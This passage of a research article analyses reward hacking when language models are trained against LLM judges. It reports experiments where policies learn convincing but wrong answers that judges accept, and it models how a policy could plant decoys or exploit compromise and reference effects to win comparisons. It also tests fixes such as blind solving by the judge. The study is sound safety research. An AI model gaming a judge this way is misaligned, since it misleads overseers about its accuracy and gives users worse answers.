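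Zhou then had the untrained model judge wrong answers from before and after training, to check that the answers had changed and not just the judge. It accepted 65% of the 4B model's wrong answers before training and 89% after. For the 8B model, the share rose from 44% to 93%. The number of wrong answers hardly changed. Those accepted after training were shorter on average, with tidy working and bad arithmetic.

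A fixed judge does not prevent reward hacking. The guarantees for SPO and its successors concern which answers the judge picks. If the judge picks a convincing mistake over a clumsy correct solution, a policy can approach the minimax winner by making convincing mistakes.

In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead of the judge's approval and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed. With the judge's approval as the reward, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. This is good evidence that the judge's errors, not the training algorithm, caused the inflation.

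### How much room there is for error

The size of the gap depends on how often the policy is wrong. Let a be its accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am.

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, so a policy that is right 90% of the time can't have a gap above 0.10. With a = 0.20, f = 0.91 and m = 0.035, the gap is about 0.72.

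Zhou deliberately kept accuracy at 20% by making the policy answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. The same 4B model solves 93% of these problems when it can reason. In runs where the policy did reason, its accuracy before training was 76 to 88%, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 percentage points. The large gap is therefore a better guide to tasks at the edge of a model's ability than to school maths. On programming problems, a smaller Qwen3 model reasoned freely but was right only 30% of the time, and the judge's acceptance rate was 28 points above accuracy before any training.

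The effect also varied between models and runs. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with three of five random seeds and did not rise significantly with the other two. In the three affected runs the answers grew longer, whereas Qwen's accepted mistakes had become shorter, so the style that wins approval differs between models. The effect was weaker with a Llama policy, probably because Llama judged its own answers more strictly.

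### Other judges and attempted fixes

A policy might be exploiting a quirk of the one judge that it trained with. Zhou tested this by showing the 4B model's wrong answers to judges that had played no part in training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
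| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures are for one random seed. Averaged over three seeds, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 44% to 65%. Llama's acceptance rate rose least, but Llama also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers fell from 27 percentage points before training to 8 afterwards.

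Adding judges to the reward did not help. When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judges accepted, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. A 14B judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%. If different judges rely on the same signs of quality, a policy that learns to produce those signs can satisfy every judge. Training a Qwen policy with a Llama judge still left a gap of 40 points.

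Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring was not enough either, as it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. That rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own final answer first and the policy's answer was accepted only if the two matched, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. Hiding the policy's answer while the judge solved the problem worked equally well, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

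Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, meaning that seeing an answer influences the judge's own solution. Part of the difference may come from token limits. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems without seeing the policy's answers could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge was limited to 256. The matching rule also replaces the judge's opinion with a mechanical check, so the method depends on the quality of the judge's own solutions. When judges picked the best of 16 programs on the programming problems, committing to a solution first reduced the gap between approval and real success from 38 to 23 points for an 8B judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

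Training with rewards from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer prevented the inflation. Across three seeds, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

The same reward would also rule out decoy effects, because a verdict that depends only on whether an answer matches the judge's own solution can't change when another answer is shown beside it. But this reward only works for questions with short, checkable answers. Two good replies about treating a burn may have almost no sentences in common, so a judge has to evaluate them some other way.

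## Tournament rewards and whether a policy can supply its own decoys

In tournament training, a judge compares several answers from the same policy at once, and the answers it picks earn the reward. Because the policy writes every answer in the comparison, it could in principle supply its own decoys. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such a reward in *Tournament-GRPO* to train a model that searches the web and writes research reports.

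Developers turn to comparisons partly because single scores stop separating good answers. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that as a policy improves, its answers' scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1, until the noise is about as large as the differences between them. Yu found that the stronger of two judges gave so many scores of 0 or 9 that half of the pairs tied. When the same judge ranked the items instead, fewer than 3% of pairs tied.

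GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common training method in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt and an update makes the above-average ones more likely. Tournament-GRPO supplies the rewards in five steps:

1. The policy writes eight reports for one query.
2. The training program shuffles them and splits them into groups of two or four.
3. A judge model reads each group alongside a list of criteria for that query. It picks one winner from a group of two, or two winners from a group of four.
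4. Each winner gets a point and enters the next round. The tournament stops when one report is left (groups of two) or two are left (groups of four).
5. The program runs the tournament up to eight times with new random groups and adds up the points.

If s is a report's total, its tournament reward is

r = (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s).

A report in the required format gets one extra point of reward. GRPO then subtracts the average reward of the eight reports from each report's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes the policy more likely to write a report if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

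### Results without a test for context effects

The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was the judge. On Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports, the untrained policy scored 32.1. After two passes through the training data, the best method based on single-answer scores reached 50.7, and a method that compared every pair of reports reached 50.6. The tournaments gave these scores:

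| Tournaments per query | Groups of two | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 47.8 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 55.0 | 50.3 |
| 8 | 53.8 | 55.1 |

The best tournament therefore beat the best single-answer method by 4.4 points. But each score comes from a single training run, and neighbouring settings differ by as much as 7.6 points. Groups of two averaged 52.0 and groups of four 51.6, so there is no sign that showing the judge four reports at a time instead of two made the policy better or worse.

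The judge that supplied the rewards also scored the final reports, so the policy may partly have learned that judge's preferences. When a different Qwen model scored the reports from after the first pass, tournament training still led. It scored 38.6 to 43.1 points, compared with 35.5 for comparing every pair and at most 33.5 for single-answer scores. This eases the concern, though models from one family may share preferences. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, tournament training led the best single-answer method by only 0.5 to 2.0 points.

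Yang and colleagues did not test whether the judge's choice between two reports depended on the other reports in the group. Shuffling doesn't rule this out, because it evens out only the effects of list order. A researcher could apply the earlier test to saved groups of four by replacing one report and checking whether the judge's preference between two unchanged reports reverses. The judge would have to rank all four, because if it only picked two winners, they could be the two reports being compared, and the result wouldn't show which one it preferred.

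The reward curve would not reveal a decoy effect either. Yang and colleagues warn that tournament rewards can't show whether training has converged, because the opponents change along with the policy. The average reward can stay the same whether every answer improves equally or some win through decoys.

### An idealised policy that writes decoys

How much a policy could gain from its own decoys can be worked out in a simple model. It is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose the policy writes three kinds of answer to a prompt: a target with share t, a competitor with share c and a decoy with share d. The judge sees three randomly sampled answers and picks one winner, which earns a reward of 1. The chances of winning are:

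| Group of three | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| No decoys | 1/3 for each answer |
| Target, competitor and decoy | 1/2 + δ for the target, 1/2 − δ for the competitor |
| One decoy and two answers of another kind | 1/2 for each of the two |
| Two decoys and one other answer | 1 for the other answer |
| Three decoys | 1/3 for each |

The number δ is the strength of the decoy effect. A target answer meets no decoys with probability (1 − d)², exactly one with probability 2d(1 − d), and two with probability d². Its average reward is therefore

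(1 − d)²/3 + d(1 − d) + d² + 2δdc = (1 − d)²/3 + d + 2δdc.

The last term comes from groups where the other two answers are a competitor and a decoy. The competitor earns the same amount with −2δdt in place of +2δdc. Since t + c = 1 − d, the target's lead is

2δd(t + c) = 2δd(1 − d).

With δ = 0.1 and d = 0.2, the lead is 0.032. If the target and competitor each have a share of 0.4, the target earns 0.429 and the competitor 0.397. A decoy wins only when all three answers are decoys, so it earns d²/3, or 0.013. GRPO rewards each answer only for its own wins, not for helping the target, so training removes the decoys that give the target its lead.

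Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory, shows how far the target gets before the decoys are gone. In the form that Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, use, the share x of each kind of answer changes at the rate

dx/dτ = x · (its reward − the average reward),

where τ is training time. One of the three answers always wins, so the average reward is always 1/3. This gives

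- for the decoy's share, dd/dτ = −d(1 − d²)/3,
- for the target's odds against the competitor, d ln(t/c)/dτ = 2δd(1 − d).

Dividing the second rate by the first removes time:

d ln(t/c)/dd = −6δ/(1 + d).

As the decoy's share falls from its starting value d₀ to zero, ln(t/c) rises by 6δ ln(1 + d₀). With δ = 0.1 and d₀ = 0.2, the rise is 0.109, which turns an even split between target and competitor into about 53:47. With the same δ, the split would reach only 60:40 even if nearly all the policy's answers were decoys at the start. With d₀ = 0.2 and δ at its maximum of 0.5, it would reach 63:37.

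A lasting difference in quality would outweigh this temporary advantage. Suppose the competitor is slightly better, which alone earns it 0.01 more than the target. This cancels the target's gain after about eleven units of training time, when decoys make up roughly 0.5% of answers, and the competitor then pulls ahead. A run that stopped earlier could still favour the target.

The effect could also go the other way. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, a label that resembled the wrong answer took probability from that answer. If a judge treats a damaged copy as a near-duplicate of the target, δ is negative, and the same calculation with δ = −0.1 gives 47:53.

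### How the update rule changes the result

The 53:47 figure depends heavily on replicator dynamics, which standard training follows only loosely. Language models turn scores into probabilities with an exponential formula called softmax. Hennes and colleagues show that the usual policy-gradient update changes each answer's score in proportion to the answer's advantage times its current probability. The scores of rare answers, including the last remaining decoys, therefore change slowly.

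*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives similar behaviour for GRPO with a checker that makes mistakes. If the checker sometimes rejects good answers, the share of bad answers falls in inverse proportion to training time, whereas under replicator dynamics the share of decoys falls exponentially. A judge who picks one winner from three must reject some good answers, so the slower rate is the better estimate for decoys.

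The slow decline of lower-reward answers also widens any early lead one top-reward answer has over another. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that when two kinds of answer earn the same top reward and others earn less, ordinary gradient training keeps increasing the odds of whichever was more common at the start. Rad and colleagues find that GRPO eventually settles on the good answer that began with the highest probability.

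With the ordinary softmax update instead of replicator dynamics, the split in this example is about 70:30 in the target's favor by the time decoys have fallen to 1% of answers, and the target is still gaining. Reaching that point takes about twenty times as much training at the same step size. A brief decoy effect could therefore decide which of two equally good answers the policy ends up writing, which would reduce the variety of answers users get but not their quality.

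A penalty for moving away from the starting model works in the opposite direction. With the usual penalty at β = 0.1 and an even starting split, fewer than 1% of outputs are decoys under the policy that best responds to its own rewards, and the target and competitor end up at about 50.4:49.6. The few remaining decoys give the target almost no lead, and the penalty pulls the two good answers back toward their original proportions.

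### The compromise effect has no such cost

A compromise effect needs extreme answers, but these may be good answers. Suppose the policy writes short, medium and long answers to a prompt, and judges like all three equally. Medium answers make up a share m of its answers, and short and long answers make up a share e each, so m = 1 − 2e. Every answer in a group of three wins with probability 1/3, unless the group has one answer of each length. In that case the medium answer wins with probability 1/3 + κ, and the short and long answers each win with probability 1/3 − κ/2.

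A medium answer meets one of each extreme with probability 2e². A short answer meets one medium and one long answer with probability 2me, and the same holds for a long answer with the extremes swapped. Their average rewards are

- medium: 1/3 + 2κe²,
- short or long: 1/3 − κme.

The medium answer's lead is κe(2e + m), which equals κe because the shares add up to 1.

If the three answers start at equal shares and κ = 0.1, the medium answer's lead is 0.033, almost the same as the target's in the decoy example. But the extremes lose only through the compromise effect, so they disappear slowly. Under replicator dynamics, the medium answer reaches 50% after 24 units of training time, 80% after 112 and 90% after 228. Decoys would fall from 20% to 1% in about nine units.

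If short and long answers start with unequal shares, the medium answer doesn't take over completely. Short and long answers lose share at the same rate, because each loses only in groups that contain the other, so the difference between their shares stays constant. If the policy starts with 40% short, 35% medium and 25% long answers, it ends with 15% short, 85% medium and no long answers.

A medium answer can also become more common when it is slightly worse. If both extremes earn 0.01 more for their quality, the medium answer's share still grows until each extreme has fallen to 10%. That balance is unstable, because any gap between the two extremes widens until the more common one takes over. But the gap grows by less than 1% per unit of training time, so a realistic training run could end long before that happens, with 80% of the answers slightly worse than the alternatives.

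In real training, the lengths of answers could help distinguish a compromise effect from a preference for length. A compromise effect would draw answers toward the middle of the policy's range, while a preference for long answers would push the whole range upward, as happened in the first round of DNO training. A narrower range alone would not be enough evidence, because training on almost any reward makes a policy's answers more alike. An experimenter would also have to show that judges choose the same medium answer less often when a longer answer replaces the short one shown with it.

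### Simplifications in the model

Both calculations treat the size of the effect as fixed, but in the hiring experiments, GPT-4's response to a decoy ranged from almost nothing to near-total reversals depending on the order of the candidates. The effect could also change during training, since the policy's answers become more alike and harder for the judge to tell apart.

Three kinds of answer are also far too few to describe what a policy can produce, because it can damage a good answer in countless ways and random sampling keeps introducing new errors. But if each damaged version counts as a separate kind of answer, it still earns less reward than the undamaged one, and training makes it less likely.

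The more serious omission is generalisation, because a real model can't adjust each answer independently. Suppose a fraction μ of target answers always comes out damaged, and training can only make the whole bundle more or less likely. The decoys then help the other answers in their own bundle. If the bundle has share a and μ is small, its lead over the competitor is approximately

μ(2δa − 1/3).

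The lead is positive only if δa is greater than 1/6. With δ = 0.1 this is impossible, because a can't exceed 1. With δ = 0.2, the bundle would already have to make up more than 83% of answers. Context effects of a few percentage points, like those in the experiment on house rents, would not give sloppy writing an advantage, though the largest swings in GPT-4's hiring decisions might.

A habit learned on one kind of prompt could also generalise to another. Barzdukas and colleagues built a small language model that answered multiple-choice questions as "Alice" half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The questions were identical apart from the label. Training only on questions labelled A made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions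 and fell from 40% to zero on the ones labelled B.

The setup was deliberately artificial and involved no decoys. But the result supports the idea that training can shift a model between kinds of answer it already gives, and that the shift can spread to prompts outside the training data. A style that wins on some prompts because of the judging format could likewise appear on prompts where it doesn't help.

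### Alternatives inside one answer

A decoy avoids the penalty if it shares the target's reward. When a chatbot lists inferior treatments beside the one it recommends, they share the reward because each win is credited to the whole answer.

Suppose a judge compares two equally good recommendations and picks the one with a list of rejected alternatives with probability 1/2 + λ. If answers with a list have share l, the average win rates are

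- with a list: l/2 + (1 − l)(1/2 + λ),
- without one: l(1/2 − λ) + (1 − l)/2.

The difference is λ for every value of l. Unlike the lead from a separate decoy, it does not fade during training. Under replicator dynamics with λ = 0.05, answers with a list rise from 50% to 90% of the policy's output in about 44 units of training time.

It is unknown whether λ is positive because of a decoy effect. Shubatt and Yang predict that an option can influence a choice even when nobody can choose it, but no experiment seems to have tested this with alternatives inside AI answers. A judge may instead favor an answer that discusses alternatives because it seems more thorough. Yang and colleagues told the model that wrote their judging criteria to cover comparisons and trade-offs where relevant, so an answer can earn credit just for discussing alternatives.

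Listing alternatives can also help the reader. For example, an answer about a mild burn might recommend cool running water and warn against butter and ice. Listing alternatives becomes reward hacking if the policy learns to include only weak ones and leave out a good one because that makes its recommendation look better.

An experiment could separate these explanations by attaching different passages of equal length to the same recommendation, A, and having judges compare each version with a fixed competitor, B:

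| Passage added to A | If a decoy effect matters | If only thoroughness matters |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives plainly worse than A but not than B | A gains most | A gains |
| Alternatives plainly worse than B but not than A | A gains less or loses | A gains equally |
| General advice with no alternatives | little change | A gains less |

The alternatives in the first two rows would have to be equally relevant and equally well explained. Otherwise the judge might respond to the quality of the passage rather than to the comparison.

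### A fixed reference answer

A reference answer can act somewhat like a permanent decoy, because its losses don't reduce the policy's reward. In the burn example, answers A and B are equally good, but by the formula fitted to phone plans, A beats D 91% of the time and B beats D 70% of the time. If D is the reference, A's reward stays about 0.21 higher than B's throughout training. With a penalty of β = 0.1 and equal starting shares, the best policy produces A about eight times as often as B.

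The reference can even favour the worse answer. Suppose B improves from 9 to 10 on brevity:

| | A | Improved B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and brevity | 9 and 5 | 5 and 10 |
| Total value | 14 | 15 |
| Predicted wins against D (8 and 4) | 91% | 75% |
| Predicted wins against each other | 40% | 60% |

A policy trained to beat D would learn to write A, while one trained on direct comparisons would learn to write B. Again, this is not strictly a decoy effect. To exploit this preference, a policy would imitate the reference and visibly improve on its every quality, even if a different kind of answer would be better overall.

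Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a reward that includes such a comparison. If an answer makes T factual claims and a checking system finds support for F of them, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if the judge prefers the answer to the base model's answer, otherwise 0),

where λ and μ are weights, unrelated to the λ and μ above. The base model, from which training started, first writes its own answer and then judges which is better.

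The comparison was meant to prevent another kind of reward hacking. In early experiments, when a model was asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then added many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was accurate and detailed but mostly irrelevant. With the full reward, the share of unsupported claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average, and the number of supported facts rose by 23%. Judges still preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's more than half the time.

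The trained policy began as a version of the base model, so it can probably predict much of the reference answer. It could then easily look better by adding a relevant fact to that answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not test whether their policy learned to do this. The factual terms in the reward would still favour a different answer if it had more supported claims, and the comparison can raise the reward by at most μ.

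### Evidence on choosing a reference

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of reference matters when ranking chatbots. They took 22 models' answers to 750 prompts and had five judge models compare every pair of answers to each prompt, which made about 866,000 comparisons. They then used each of the 22 models in turn as the reference, ranked the models by their results against it, and checked how well each ranking agreed with human votes on Chatbot Arena.

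Kendall's tau, the measure of agreement, runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Agreement was 0.18 to 0.31 higher with the best reference than with the worst, depending on the judge. Switching judges changed agreement by up to 0.18 when the judges compared every pair, so the choice of reference mattered at least as much as the choice of judge.

The strongest and weakest models were the worst references. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about which of the other models was better. For an average pair of models, the results against o3 differed on 45% of prompts, compared with 61% against o3 Mini. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that an evaluator would need about 1,370 prompts with o3 as the reference, or 1,010 with o3 Mini, to detect that one model does better than another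 on 55% of the prompts where their results differ.

This is strong evidence that a reference can distort a ranking, but the distortion comes from lost information, not from how easy it is to see that one answer is better on every quality. The researchers did not compare answers that resembled the reference with equally good answers that differed from it. But their result points to a practical problem in training. As a policy improves, nearly all its answers may beat a fixed reference, and the reward then stops distinguishing between them.

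A reference that improves with the policy avoids this problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested one in *ArenaRL*, comparing each sampled answer with the answer the current policy gives when randomness is off. On travel-planning tasks, the resulting policy won 27.8% of comparisons with a fixed set of baseline answers. A policy trained on a knockout tournament won 32.5%, and one trained on all pairs won 32.9%.

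The gap between the reference method and the knockout tournament comes entirely from one of the five tasks, searching for nearby places, where the reference method won 41.3% and the knockout tournament won 69.9%. On the other four, the reference method did slightly better on average, winning 24.4% against 23.2%, with half as many comparisons. These results are therefore weak evidence against using a single reference, and the final test also relied on fixed references.

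*Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new answer with the current best, worst and median of the policy's other answers to the same prompt. This keeps the opponents close to the policy's level, but it also lets the policy influence them again. If the worst answer is a damaged copy of A, A will beat it more reliably than B will, even though each comparison contains only two answers.

*Reasoning Arena* then estimates one strength for each answer from all its results, instead of counting wins. This corrects for some answers having faced weaker opponents, but not for A being easier than B to compare with a particular opponent. If A and B are evenly matched against each other but have different records against the damaged copy, one strength per answer can't fit both results.
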